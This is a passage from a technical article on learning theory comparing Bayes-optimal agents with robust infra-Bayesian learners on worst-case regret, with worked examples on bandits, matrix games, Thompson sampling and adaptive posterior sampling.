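This result and the next have short derivations that use only the definitions and the minimax theorem. I did not take them from a published theorem about Bayesian agents and credal sets.

Suppose some learner π′ has regret of at most B against every hypothesis in the class. This means that its regret is at most B for every pair (M, θ), so its average regret is also at most B, whatever the prior. The Bayes-optimal policy π* has the lowest average regret of all policies, and therefore

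$$\mathrm{BR}(\pi^*,\rho)\le\mathrm{BR}(\pi',\rho)\le B.$$

The best choice of π′ is a learner that attains the minimax regret, so the Bayes-optimal agent's average regret is at most the minimax regret. (If no policy attains the minimum exactly, the same argument works with policies that come arbitrarily close.)

In linear imprecise bandits, Appel and Kosoy's √T bound thus applies to the Bayesian's average regret. For 1-bounded robust Markov decision processes, the agent inherits both the T^(2/3) and √T bounds, and the smaller one at the current horizon applies. If someone later proves a better bound for a new algorithm, the Bayesian's average regret will satisfy it too, without any change to the agent.

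The prior can be very strange, and nature's behaviour under it can depend on the whole history, as long as each environment in the prior is consistent with the hypothesis paired with it. The argument also assumes that the agent maximises expected reward under the prior, but *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* points out that finding the Bayes-optimal policy is usually computationally intractable. An agent that approximates this policy inherits the bound plus whatever expected reward it loses through the approximation.

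### The least favourable prior

The Bayesian's average regret is far below the minimax regret when the prior makes learning easy, and equal to it under the least favourable prior.

To see why, we can treat the whole problem as a single zero-sum game. Before play, the learner picks a complete policy and nature picks a pair (M, θ). The learner's loss is its regret. Suppose there are finitely many actions, outcomes and hypotheses, the horizon is fixed, and each credal set is a polytope. The learner then has finitely many deterministic policies. Expected reward is linear in each distribution nature chooses, so nature can maximize regret by always choosing vertices of the credal sets, and therefore needs only finitely many environments.

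Both players may randomise. A random choice of policy is a randomised learner, and a random choice of pair is a prior. The minimax theorem, which Kosoy's thesis states for finite zero-sum games, then gives

$$\min_\pi\max_{(M,\theta)}\mathrm{Regret}(\pi;M,\theta)=\max_\rho\min_\pi\mathrm{BR}(\pi,\rho).$$

The left-hand side is the minimax regret, and the right-hand side is the Bayes-optimal agent's average regret under the prior that maximizes it. Versions of the minimax theorem for infinite games can replace finiteness with compactness and continuity, but some such condition is necessary.

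A simple example is the two-button trap from the previous section, where the first press fixes the reward at 1 or 0 per step for n steps. If the agent gives probability 0.8 to the left button being the good one, it presses left, and its average regret is 0.2n. With a probability of 0.5, its average regret is n/2, which equals the minimax regret, so the even prior is least favourable.

But with the even prior, pressing left is as good on average as tossing a coin. The coin toss has a regret of n/2 under either hypothesis. Pressing left has no regret if the left button is good and a regret of n, twice the minimax regret, if it isn't.

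A learner that attains the minimax regret is Bayes-optimal under a least favourable prior. Its regret is at most the minimax regret on every pair, so its average regret can't be higher, and no policy has a lower average under this prior. But a policy that is Bayes-optimal under this prior may not attain the minimax regret, because it can have the same average and much higher worst-case regret.

### Guessing a coin

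The difference can be as large as the reward that the robust learner guarantees. Suppose a learner guesses how a coin will land in each of 1,000 rounds and earns 1 for each correct guess. Nature can use any rule to choose how the coin lands, but it can't see the guess beforehand.

In the notation for credal sets, an arm is a probability x of guessing heads, and the outcome is the guess and the coin. The hypothesis M allows every distribution in which the guess is heads with probability x, independently of the coin. An arm guarantees an expected reward of min(x, 1 − x), so the maximin value is ½, attained at x = ½. The robust benchmark is 500, and a learner that guesses at random always meets it in expectation.

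Suppose a Bayesian agent believes the coin is fair and the flips are independent. Under that belief, every guess has an even chance of being right, so every policy is Bayes-optimal, with an average regret of zero. The table shows the expected rewards. The "repeat the last flip" policy starts by guessing heads.

| Policy | Average under fair flips | If every flip is tails | Against an opponent that knows the policy |
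|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Always guess heads | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat the last flip | 500 | 999 | 0 |

The minimax regret is also zero, so fair flips are a least favourable prior. But "always guess heads" has a regret of 500 if every flip is tails. The probability that this policy's regret exceeds 50 is only about 0.0007 under the agent's prior. Nature can choose such an unlikely event, but an agent that trusts its prior has no reason to protect itself against it.

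The fair-flip prior doesn't exclude any sequence of flips, so giving every sequence some probability is not enough. Observing the flips doesn't help either. The agent is certain that they are independent, so it still gives heads a probability of ½ after 900 tails in a row. An agent that was unsure of the coin's bias would soon switch to guessing tails.

No prior over sequences of flips guarantees that every Bayes-optimal policy solves the problem. For any such prior, some Bayes-optimal policy never randomises, because the agent can always guess the side it thinks more likely. Nature can make all of that policy's guesses wrong by choosing the opposite side each time. If a prior has only one Bayes-optimal policy, that policy therefore earns nothing in the worst case. The underlying difference, noted in Kosoy's thesis, is that some deterministic decision is always optimal under a single prior,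 whereas a randomised decision can have a strictly better worst case under a credal set.

Wald's classical theorem on decision rules does not close the gap. It shows that, under suitable conditions, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior or is a limit of such rules. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The theorem supports the view that a sensible learner acts as if it had a prior, but "always guess heads" is also admissible here. All policies have the same average performance over the 2^1000 equally likely sequences, so any policy that does better than "always guess heads" on one sequence must do worse on another.

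### A prior that believes in the worst case

A suitable prior protects a Bayesian agent in the coin game if nature can see the *probability* x, but not the guess itself, before choosing the coin. The definition of a consistent environment allows nature's choice to depend on x, because θ(h)(a) may depend on the arm. Suppose the agent is certain that nature chooses tails when x > ½, chooses heads when x < ½ and flips a fair coin when x = ½. Its expected reward per round is then min(x, 1 − x), so the only optimal choice is x = ½. Every Bayes-optimal policy therefore guesses at random on every round and earns 500 in expectation, whatever nature actually does.

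Here the Bayesian gets the worst-case guarantee by believing that nature always does its worst. The same prior works for any known crisp hypothesis, as long as the agent behaves sensibly after events it had considered impossible. Expected reward under the prior does not restrict behaviour after such events. The agent would choose the arm with the highest guarantee, as a maximin learner does.

This method doesn't extend to learning which hypothesis is true. In the two-button trap, each hypothesis assigns a single outcome to each button, so nature has no harmful response to choose, and no prior makes the coin toss the only optimal policy. If the agent assumes nature's worst response under each hypothesis, a different permitted response can also make its posterior misleading.

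### High regret in a likely environment

One could object that these failures involve very unlikely environments or arbitrary choices between equally good policies. In an ordinary Bayesian problem, a substantial prior probability does limit the regret in an environment. Regret is the shortfall against the best policy for each environment, so it is never negative. If the average regret under the prior is at most B, the regret in an environment with prior probability w is therefore at most B/w.

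*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a long-run version of this argument, in which the discount rate goes to 1. If a countable class of environments is learnable and the prior gives each of them a positive probability, the Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. (In that setting, learning means that regret goes to zero as a share of the total possible reward.)

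Robust regret in a single environment can be negative, so the argument with B/w fails. Suppose the safe arm pays 0.5, and the agent knows that the uncertain arm's expected payoff is always at least 0.7. The agent considers two environments equally likely:

- **Plain:** The uncertain arm pays 0.7 throughout.
- **Patient:** If the agent plays the safe arm for the first 250 rounds, the uncertain arm then pays 1 on every remaining round. Otherwise, it pays 0.7.

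| Policy | Reward in "plain" | Reward in "patient" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play the uncertain arm | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Play the safe arm for 250 rounds, then the uncertain arm | 650 | 875 | 762.5 |

The Bayes-optimal agent waits. Waiting is strictly better on average, so there is no tie between policies. The agent's average regret is −62.5, below the minimax regret of zero, but its regret in the plain environment is 50. If the waiting period is always a quarter of the game, this regret grows in proportion to T, even though the agent gave the plain environment a probability of ½.

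A robust learner has nothing to learn here, since always playing the uncertain arm meets the maximin benchmark in both environments. Under the classical definition of regret, however, this pair of environments can't be learned, because the agent must decide whether to wait before it knows which environment it is in. The theorem about learnable classes therefore does not apply. Even a harmless credal set contains environments with such traps, which matter for a Bayesian agent but do not affect the maximin benchmark.

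Waiting isn't irrational, because the agent risks 50 for an equal chance of gaining 175, which is an excellent bet if the probabilities are right. Whether it should take the bet depends on where the probability of ½ came from. If it came from good data about similar environments, the robust learner is giving up reward for no good reason. But if the agent assigned ½ only because it had to put some number in its prior, it has no evidence that the bet is favourable.

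### Finding the least favourable prior

Calculating the least favourable prior once and then acting as a Bayesian may not avoid these problems, because the right prior can change with the horizon T. In the search for a hidden cap on a high-dimensional ball, for example, nature chooses at random among at least 2T positions. This random choice amounts to a prior, so the lower bound applies to the Bayesian's average regret too.

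In a game of 1,000 rounds, nature needs 2,000 positions. If it keeps the same 2,000 positions for a game of a million rounds, the learner can try one arm in each position and find the cap within 2,000 rounds, so the learner loses on at most 0.2% of the rounds. To keep the longer game hard, nature needs about two million positions and a shallower cap. A prior chosen for the shorter game is therefore far from least favourable in the longer one.

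Finding the prior also means solving the minimax problem. With two arms and two outcomes, there are 4^T possible histories after T rounds, or about a million for T = 10 and about 10⁶⁰ for T = 100. Special structure can make the calculation much easier, as in the coin game. Even when the prior is known, the designer still has to pick the right policy among the Bayes-optimal ones, as in that game.

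The equality between minimax regret and the largest Bayesian regret is more useful for proofs. To show that some learner has low worst-case regret, it is enough to show that a Bayesian can have low average regret under every prior. Abernethy and colleagues (2009) used minimax duality of this kind for online convex optimisation, where the learner sees the adversary's whole move after each round. Bubeck and colleagues (2015) used it to prove a √T rate, up to logarithmic factors, for one-dimensional convex bandits. They showed that an algorithm with this rate exists but did not construct one. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) proved a minimax theorem for partial monitoring, in which the learner has finitely many actions and sees only a signal that may not reveal its reward.

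All three concern hindsight regret, so they don't directly imply the equality for the maximin benchmark. In the finite case, the equality follows from the ordinary minimax theorem, because the benchmark T·max f^M is a fixed number for each pair. For infinite classes such as linear imprecise bandits, one would have to check the compactness and continuity conditions separately.

### A prior over hypotheses only

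An agent can also use a prior without averaging over nature's choices. It gives each hypothesis M a weight w(M), but keeps the worst case within each hypothesis, and minimises

$$\sum_M w(M)\,\mathrm{REG}(\pi,M,T).$$

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls such a policy infra-Bayes-optimal. Since REG can't be negative, the argument with B/w works again. If some learner has regret of at most B on every hypothesis, the minimising policy satisfies

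$$\mathrm{REG}(\pi,M,T)\le\frac{B}{w(M)}$$

for every hypothesis with positive weight. In the example with the plain and patient environments, there is only one hypothesis, so this agent must have zero regret against it. It can't take the gamble of waiting.

The weights change the constant in the bound but not how the bound grows with T. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the bound is 1,000 times larger than B. If B grows like √T, guaranteeing the same average shortfall takes a million times as many rounds. For a continuous class in which each hypothesis has weight zero, the inequality gives no bound without a further argument. Like the ordinary Bayes-optimal policy, this one is usually intractable to compute. But the inequality holds for every policy that minimises the weighted sum, so the agent doesn't need a least favourable prior or a special rule for choosing between equally good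 policies.

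## Where Bayesian agents lose the worst-case guarantee

An ordinary Bayesian agent puts a prior on nature's behaviour as well as on the hypotheses, and it can lose the worst-case guarantee for several unrelated reasons. A Bayesian would respond to each differently, and some of the responses are good.

### Gains in kind environments hide losses in hostile ones

The inequality that limits regret in an environment of prior weight w to B/w only works if regret is never negative. Suppose instead that regret can fall as low as −L in the other environments. An average regret of at most B then implies only that regret in the environment of weight w is at most

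$$\frac{B+(1-w)L}{w}.$$

In the example with the plain and patient environments, w = ½, B = −62.5 and L = 175, so the formula gives 50, which is exactly what the waiting agent loses in the plain environment. L usually grows in proportion to T, so the formula allows linear regret even if B is zero.

Experiments in *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) show how large the hidden losses can be. Each game used a random payoff table with ten actions for the learner and five outcomes for nature, and lasted 1,000 rounds. In one test, nature followed a mixed strategy that changed at random every 50 rounds. In the other, nature knew the table and the learner's strategy and always chose the outcome that was worst for the learner on average.

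Two of the algorithms were "naive", meaning they ignored nature's choices and treated the problem as an ordinary stochastic bandit. Thompson sampling draws one payoff table at random from its posterior and plays the maximin strategy for that table. K-learning uses its posterior to calculate an optimistic value for each action. UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each uncertain entry of the table.

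| Algorithm | Mean reward, changing nature | Rounds with negative reward | Mean reward, hostile nature | Rounds with negative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive UCB | 1.269 | 14.1% | −1.710 | 100% |
| Naive Thompson sampling | 1.159 | 15.9% | −1.703 | 100% |
| Exp3 | 1.092 | 9.0% | 0.180 | 19.5% |
| UCB | 0.995 | 3.4% | 0.299 | 18.8% |
| K-learning | 0.935 | 0.7% | 0.421 | 5.1% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.787 | 2.3% | 0.027 | 37.4% |

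Naive UCB did best against the changing nature and worst against the hostile one. Someone choosing between naive UCB and K-learning by average reward would pick naive UCB unless the hostile nature had a probability above about 14%. These algorithms are not Bayes-optimal, but a Bayes-optimal agent also accepts a worse result in the worst case for a higher average reward.

A Bayesian can reply that this is the right choice if the hostile nature is that unlikely, and that anyone who fears it more should give it more weight. But "hostile nature" covers many environments. Suppose there are two arms and two outcomes, and nature can choose between two distributions for each arm. A deterministic rule for nature must choose a distribution for each arm after every possible history. Over five rounds, that makes 682 binary choices, so there are about 10²⁰⁵ rules, and an even prior gives each a weight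 of about 10⁻²⁰⁵.

The prior doesn't have to be uniform, and its effect depends on the total weight it gives to environments that hurt the agent. A prior that favours simple rules can give substantial weight to an environment that follows a simple pattern. But an opponent that anticipates the agent has to predict the agent's choices, so its rule is usually at least as complicated as the agent's policy. A designer could add this opponent to the prior by hand, but that would change the Bayes-optimal policy, and a different opponent would then be the dangerous one.

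### A true hypothesis can lose to a false one

A prior over nature's behaviour also affects what the agent learns. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) warns in general terms that a Bayesian agent can become confidently wrong if its model class leaves out the truth. A small example shows how this happens with a credal set.

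On each round, the agent sees two bits, u and v, whatever it does. It can take a safe reward of 0.6 or a bet that pays 1 if u = 1. It considers two hypotheses equally likely:

- **M₁:** u is 1 with probability 0.9. There is no constraint on v.
- **M₂:** u is a fair coin flip, and v is 0 with probability 0.99, independently of u.

A Bayesian needs a probability for v under M₁ too, so the agent treats v as a fair coin flip. Suppose that u in fact follows M₁ and that v is always 0. M₁ is then true and M₂ is false, but the likelihoods favour M₂:

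| | u = 1, v = 0 | u = 0, v = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under M₁, with v filled in as fair | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Probability under M₂ | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Factor by which the odds shift towards M₂ | 1.1 | 9.9 |

M₂ gains on every round, whichever value u takes. The average gain is 0.9 ln 1.1 + 0.1 ln 9.9, or about 0.315 nats (units of natural logarithm) per round.

The agent takes the bet only while it gives M₁ a probability above ¼. It therefore switches to the safe reward after the first round with u = 0, or after 12 rounds if u is 1 every time, and it never switches back. M₁ guarantees 0.9 per round, so the agent then falls 0.3 short of that each round, or nearly 300 over 1,000 rounds.

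M₁ predicts u better than M₂ does, by about 0.368 nats per round. But M₁ makes no prediction about v, so the agent added a fair coin flip for v, and the posterior penalises M₁ for that flip by about 0.683 nats per round.

One could object that the agent should have used a richer prior for v. If M₁ treats v as a coin with a uniform prior over its bias, it assigns probability 1/(n + 1) to n zeros in a row. The total log loss from predicting v is then only ln(n + 1) instead of 0.693n. On average, M₁ overtakes M₂ by the fifth round and stays ahead.

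This repairs the example, but a different pattern in v would cause the same problem. If v alternates between 0 and 1, an unknown bias is a poor model, and a false hypothesis that predicts the alternation can outweigh it in the posterior. Whether any prior for v is rich enough depends on whether the prior or v is fixed first.

If the agent knows all the rival hypotheses in advance, and each assigns a single distribution to every outcome, a general solution is to use an equal mixture of the rivals' predictions for v under M₁. With K rivals, M₁'s total loss on v exceeds that of any one rival by at most ln K, while its advantage on u keeps growing.

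Whatever prior M₁ uses for v, some rival outperforms it. Suppose that on every round v takes the value that is less likely under the prior. M₁'s loss on v is then at least 0.693 nats per round, while a rival built to predict this sequence has almost no loss. M₁'s advantage of 0.368 on u is too small to offset the difference.

The mixture is also harder to define when the rival hypotheses are credal sets, because the probabilities that each one leaves unspecified must then come from the others. The market estimator from earlier avoids this, since the bettor for M₁ takes the market's forecast of v and so loses nothing on it. Even repairing the posterior perfectly would protect only decisions that depend on u. If the reward depended on v, the agent would still rely on probabilities it had made up.

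### Thompson sampling and the informed opponent

In the experiments above, Thompson sampling did badly against the hostile nature even though it used the payoff table's structure. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that this can continue indefinitely. Their example is a game in which the learner picks a column and the opponent picks a row:

$$\begin{pmatrix} r & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad r=1 \text{ or } r=-1 \text{ with equal probability.}$$

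The entries are the learner's payoffs. If r = 1, the learner should always pick the first column, and the value of the game is 0. If r = −1, it should pick each column half the time, and the value is −½.

Suppose r = 1 and the opponent, who knows this, always picks the second row. The learner never sees the entry that contains r, so its posterior stays at even odds. On half the rounds, Thompson sampling draws r = −1 and mixes the two columns equally. It therefore picks the second column a quarter of the time and loses 1 whenever it does, so its regret is T/4.

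This seems to conflict with a result by Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*. They study games with S states that continue without resets, in which the learner knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. At the start of each phase, their algorithm draws transition probabilities from its posterior and plays the maximin strategy for that draw until the phase ends. This is Thompson sampling too, and they prove a Bayesian regret bound of

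$$\tilde O\big(HS\sqrt{AT}\big)$$

against an arbitrary opponent whose moves may depend on the whole history. Here A is the number of joint actions, and H limits how much the starting state can matter in the long run. They also assume that, whatever stationary strategy the opponent uses, the learner can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time. This rules out traps.

The two results are compatible because they use "arbitrary opponent" differently. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues describe the learner's current action as the only thing hidden from the opponent. But their regret formula first averages over the prior and then takes the worst opponent strategy, so the opponent must use the same strategy in every game the prior allows. It can react to the history, but it can't choose its strategy based on which game is the true one.

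The matrix game shows how much this matters. The table gives Thompson sampling's regret per round against two opponents.

| Opponent | If r = 1 | If r = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the second row | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Knows r and plays the optimal strategy for it | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |

An opponent who doesn't know r can also pick the second row forever, but this is a mistake if r = −1. The learner gains exactly as much from that mistake as it loses when r = 1, so the average regret is zero. An opponent who knows r avoids the mistake, so the average regret is linear in T.

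The proof of the Bayesian bound requires that, given the history, the true game and the game drawn by posterior sampling have the same distribution. This holds if the opponent's moves depend only on the history. If they also depend on the true game, they carry information about it, and a posterior that ignores this information is wrong. In the example, an opponent who picks the second row a hundred consecutive times almost certainly knows that r = 1, but the learner's posterior is still at even odds.

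Yueh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games*, prove a similar bound for K episodes of length H. The posterior-sampling player's expected regret is of order

$$HS\sqrt{ABHK\log(SABHK)}$$

when its opponent follows an arbitrary learning algorithm, where A and B are now the two players' numbers of actions.

Thompson sampling is only one way to use a posterior, and it fails here because its random draws are sometimes too pessimistic. The average of r is zero, so against an opponent who doesn't know r, the first column is at least as good in expectation as the second, whichever row the opponent picks. K-learning always picks the first column and has no regret when r = 1. An agent whose prior included informed opponents would also infer r from the opponent's moves.

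O'Donoghue and colleagues prove bounds of order √(mkT), up to logarithms, for both UCB and K-learning in games with m rows and k columns. The UCB bound holds for every payoff table, even if the opponent knows the table. The K-learning bound is an average over the prior, and its proof assumes that the opponent's strategy depends only on the shared history, so it does not cover an opponent who knows the table. K-learning's good results against the hostile nature are therefore experimental and do not follow from the theorem. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023) describes a game with two rows and two columns in which UCB's regret is at least of order √(T log T), while newer algorithms achieve (log T)².

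Robust regret allows informed opponents, because the worst consistent environment can differ for each hypothesis, so a bound for uninformed opponents is not enough. The Bayes-optimal agent from the previous section keeps its average guarantee against informed opponents only because its prior is over pairs of hypotheses and environments, and so captures the dependence between them.

### Changing the benchmark

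A Bayesian might also object that the maximin benchmark is too low, which allows negative regret, and propose comparing the agent with the best policy for the actual environment instead. Regret would then never be negative, and the B/w inequality would hold again.

In the plain and patient environments, the best policies earn 700 and 875. A learner that waits with probability 7/9 has a regret of about 39 in both environments, and no learner has a lower worst-case regret. If the waiting period is always a quarter of the game, this regret grows in proportion to T. The inequality holds again with the new benchmark, but B is now so large that the inequality guarantees very little.

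The best fixed decision in hindsight is a less demanding benchmark, since it takes nature's choices as given. It still rewards a learner for exploiting weak opponents. O'Donoghue and colleagues give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who picks scissors 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each. Exp3 gradually learns to play rock, which earns 0.4 per round on average, while a maximin learner keeps mixing evenly and averages 0. But if the opponent switches to paper, the Exp3 learner loses almost every round until it adapts.

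For some problems, no learner can keep its regret against the hindsight benchmark reasonably low. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* explains why the difficulty depends on the convex hull of the model class. Nature can pick a model at random each round with the same probabilities, which looks to the learner like a single fixed model that mixes the others. A learner that can handle every sequence of models must therefore also handle every mixture.

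Mixing Markov decision processes (MDPs) makes them much harder to learn. Suppose nature secretly picks one of several MDPs at the start of each episode. Each may be easy to learn by itself, but the states no longer contain all the information the learner needs, because they don't show which MDP is in force.

The DEC shows the size of the difference. With S states, A actions and H steps, the offset DEC for a fixed MDP is at most a polynomial in S, A and H, divided by the price of information γ. For mixtures, it is at least

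$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,H)}}{24\,\gamma}$$

once γ is large enough. With ten states, ten steps and five actions, the numerator is about two million. This exponential growth matches the hindsight lower bound for the combination lock.

The lower bound applies to both Bayesian and robust learners, so it doesn't favour either. Because of this bound, anyone comparing the two has to specify the benchmark.

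### The first implemented infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal and colleagues present what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. They measure regret against the best policy for someone who knows the true world, so their results show how much performance the agent loses, relative to that policy, by being robust.

The agent's beliefs are a finite set of evaluators, each consisting of a scaled probability distribution plus a constant. The agent scores each policy by the lowest value any evaluator gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest score. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds their value to the constant so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. With a single evaluator, the calculation reduces to Bayes' rule. In four ordinary two-armed bandits, an agent with a single evaluator made the same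 choices as a Bayesian one.

The first test of robustness has two arms whose chances of paying 1 can change on every round. The chance for arm 1 stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and the chance for arm 2 between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays arm 2, because 0.4 is the higher guarantee. At worst, it loses an average of 0.3 per round, when the chances are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. The Bayesian agents are each certain of one extreme case, and those that favour arm 1 can lose an average of 0.5 per round. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The test therefore shows that a bad prior can do harm, but not that a Bayesian needs credal sets to choose well here.

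In a second test, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the arm that pays more often also has a small chance of a −1,000 reward. The infra-Bayesian agent has a prior on which arm pays more often, but not on whether the world is risky.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
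|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian whose prior is badly wrong, and exactly as well as one whose prior is right. In mostly safe worlds, however, its median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian's.

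The regret figures are consistent with games of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe. Such a pull adds 9.6 to regret on average, and pulling the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 in mostly safe worlds then means that it pulled the worse arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. It lost almost nothing by the maximin standard, because the highest reward any arm guarantees is about 0.3 per round if the world may be risky.

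With these numbers, a Bayesian agent that maximises its expected reward on each round avoids the better-paying arm whenever it gives the risky world a probability above 4%. It therefore fails this test only if its prior for that world is below 4%, and a designer unsure about the risk could easily have chosen a higher one. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a prior probability for the risky world, but it is as cautious in safe worlds as in risky ones.

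Aryal and colleagues also test the agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. The agent follows the best policy, taking only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. It already knows the payoffs and the accuracy, so this tests planning, not learning.

The implementation handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and a small set of hypotheses, and Aryal and colleagues note that their regret bounds are still linear. Their experiments therefore don't test the √T theorems for linear bandits or robust MDPs. They also don't compare the agent with Exp3 or any other adversarial bandit algorithm.

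### Beliefs chosen afresh on every round

The strongest constructive Bayesian reply is to stop using a fixed prior. *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning* (Xu and Zeevi, 2023) describes algorithms that choose a new belief on every round, update it with Bayes' rule and act on the posterior. Their regret bounds hold in the worst case, and the designer does not have to specify a prior.

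The learner carries over only one thing from round to round, a distribution q over which decision will turn out best in hindsight. In the simplest version, called Adaptive Posterior Sampling, each round has four steps:

1. The learner finds a joint belief ν about the current model M and the best decision a*, by the rule below.
2. It draws a decision a from q.
3. It observes the outcome o and updates ν with Bayes' rule.
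4. The posterior distribution of a* becomes the new q, and the learner discards the rest of ν.

The rule in step 1 is to maximise

$$\mathbb E\Big[f^M(a^*)-f^M(a)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\nu(a^*\mid a,o),\,q\big)\Big],$$

where f^M is the mean reward under M, η is a positive learning rate, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior moves away from q. Xu and Zeevi call this quantity the Algorithmic Information Ratio. Maximising it produces a belief under which the learner expects high regret and little information, so the learner prepares for a difficult environment on every round. This resembles a search for a least favourable prior, but the learner repeats it as the game goes on instead of solving the whole game in advance.

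They prove that any algorithm with N possible decisions, where N is finite, has hindsight regret of at most (log N)/η plus the expected sum of these maximised values. Adaptive Posterior Sampling has regret of order √(KT log K) with K arms, and of order d√T for linear bandits in d dimensions. These match the usual bounds for Thompson sampling, which need a correct prior.

In the game of guessing 1,000 coin flips, the explicit version of the bound is about 129. If every flip is tails, the algorithm therefore earns at least 871 in expectation, whereas a Bayesian that is certain the flips are fair may earn nothing. The better of the two fixed guesses always earns at least 500, so the algorithm still earns at least 371 in expectation against an opponent who knows the algorithm but can't see its guess in advance.

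Other evidence also suggests that Bayesian calculations suit adversarial problems. Analyses of Bayesian algorithms often use the information ratio, which compares expected regret with the information gained about the best decision. *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* shows that one version of this ratio equals the DEC of the convex hull, up to constants. The worst prior is therefore about as difficult for the learner as the worst adversary.

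The method gives up a single coherent prior, so its beliefs on successive rounds need not come from any one distribution over environments. We therefore can't automatically apply the argument that a Bayes-optimal agent never picks an action that is worse under every possible observation.

The results also don't cover most of the problems for which credal sets were introduced. In the adversarial setting, Xu and Zeevi use single-valued models and the hindsight benchmark. With few arms, their bound also limits robust regret, because robust regret never exceeds hindsight regret. But neither the K-armed bound nor the linear bandit bound covers the traffic example, and in robust MDPs the exponential lower bound rules out a useful hindsight guarantee. Their reinforcement learning results use a different version of the method, which assumes that the true model is fixed.

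Extending the same approach to those problems would require a benchmark based on the maximin value of a credal-set hypothesis, and beliefs about both the hypothesis and nature's choices within it. It would also require a proof that the maximised values stay small enough to give √T regret.
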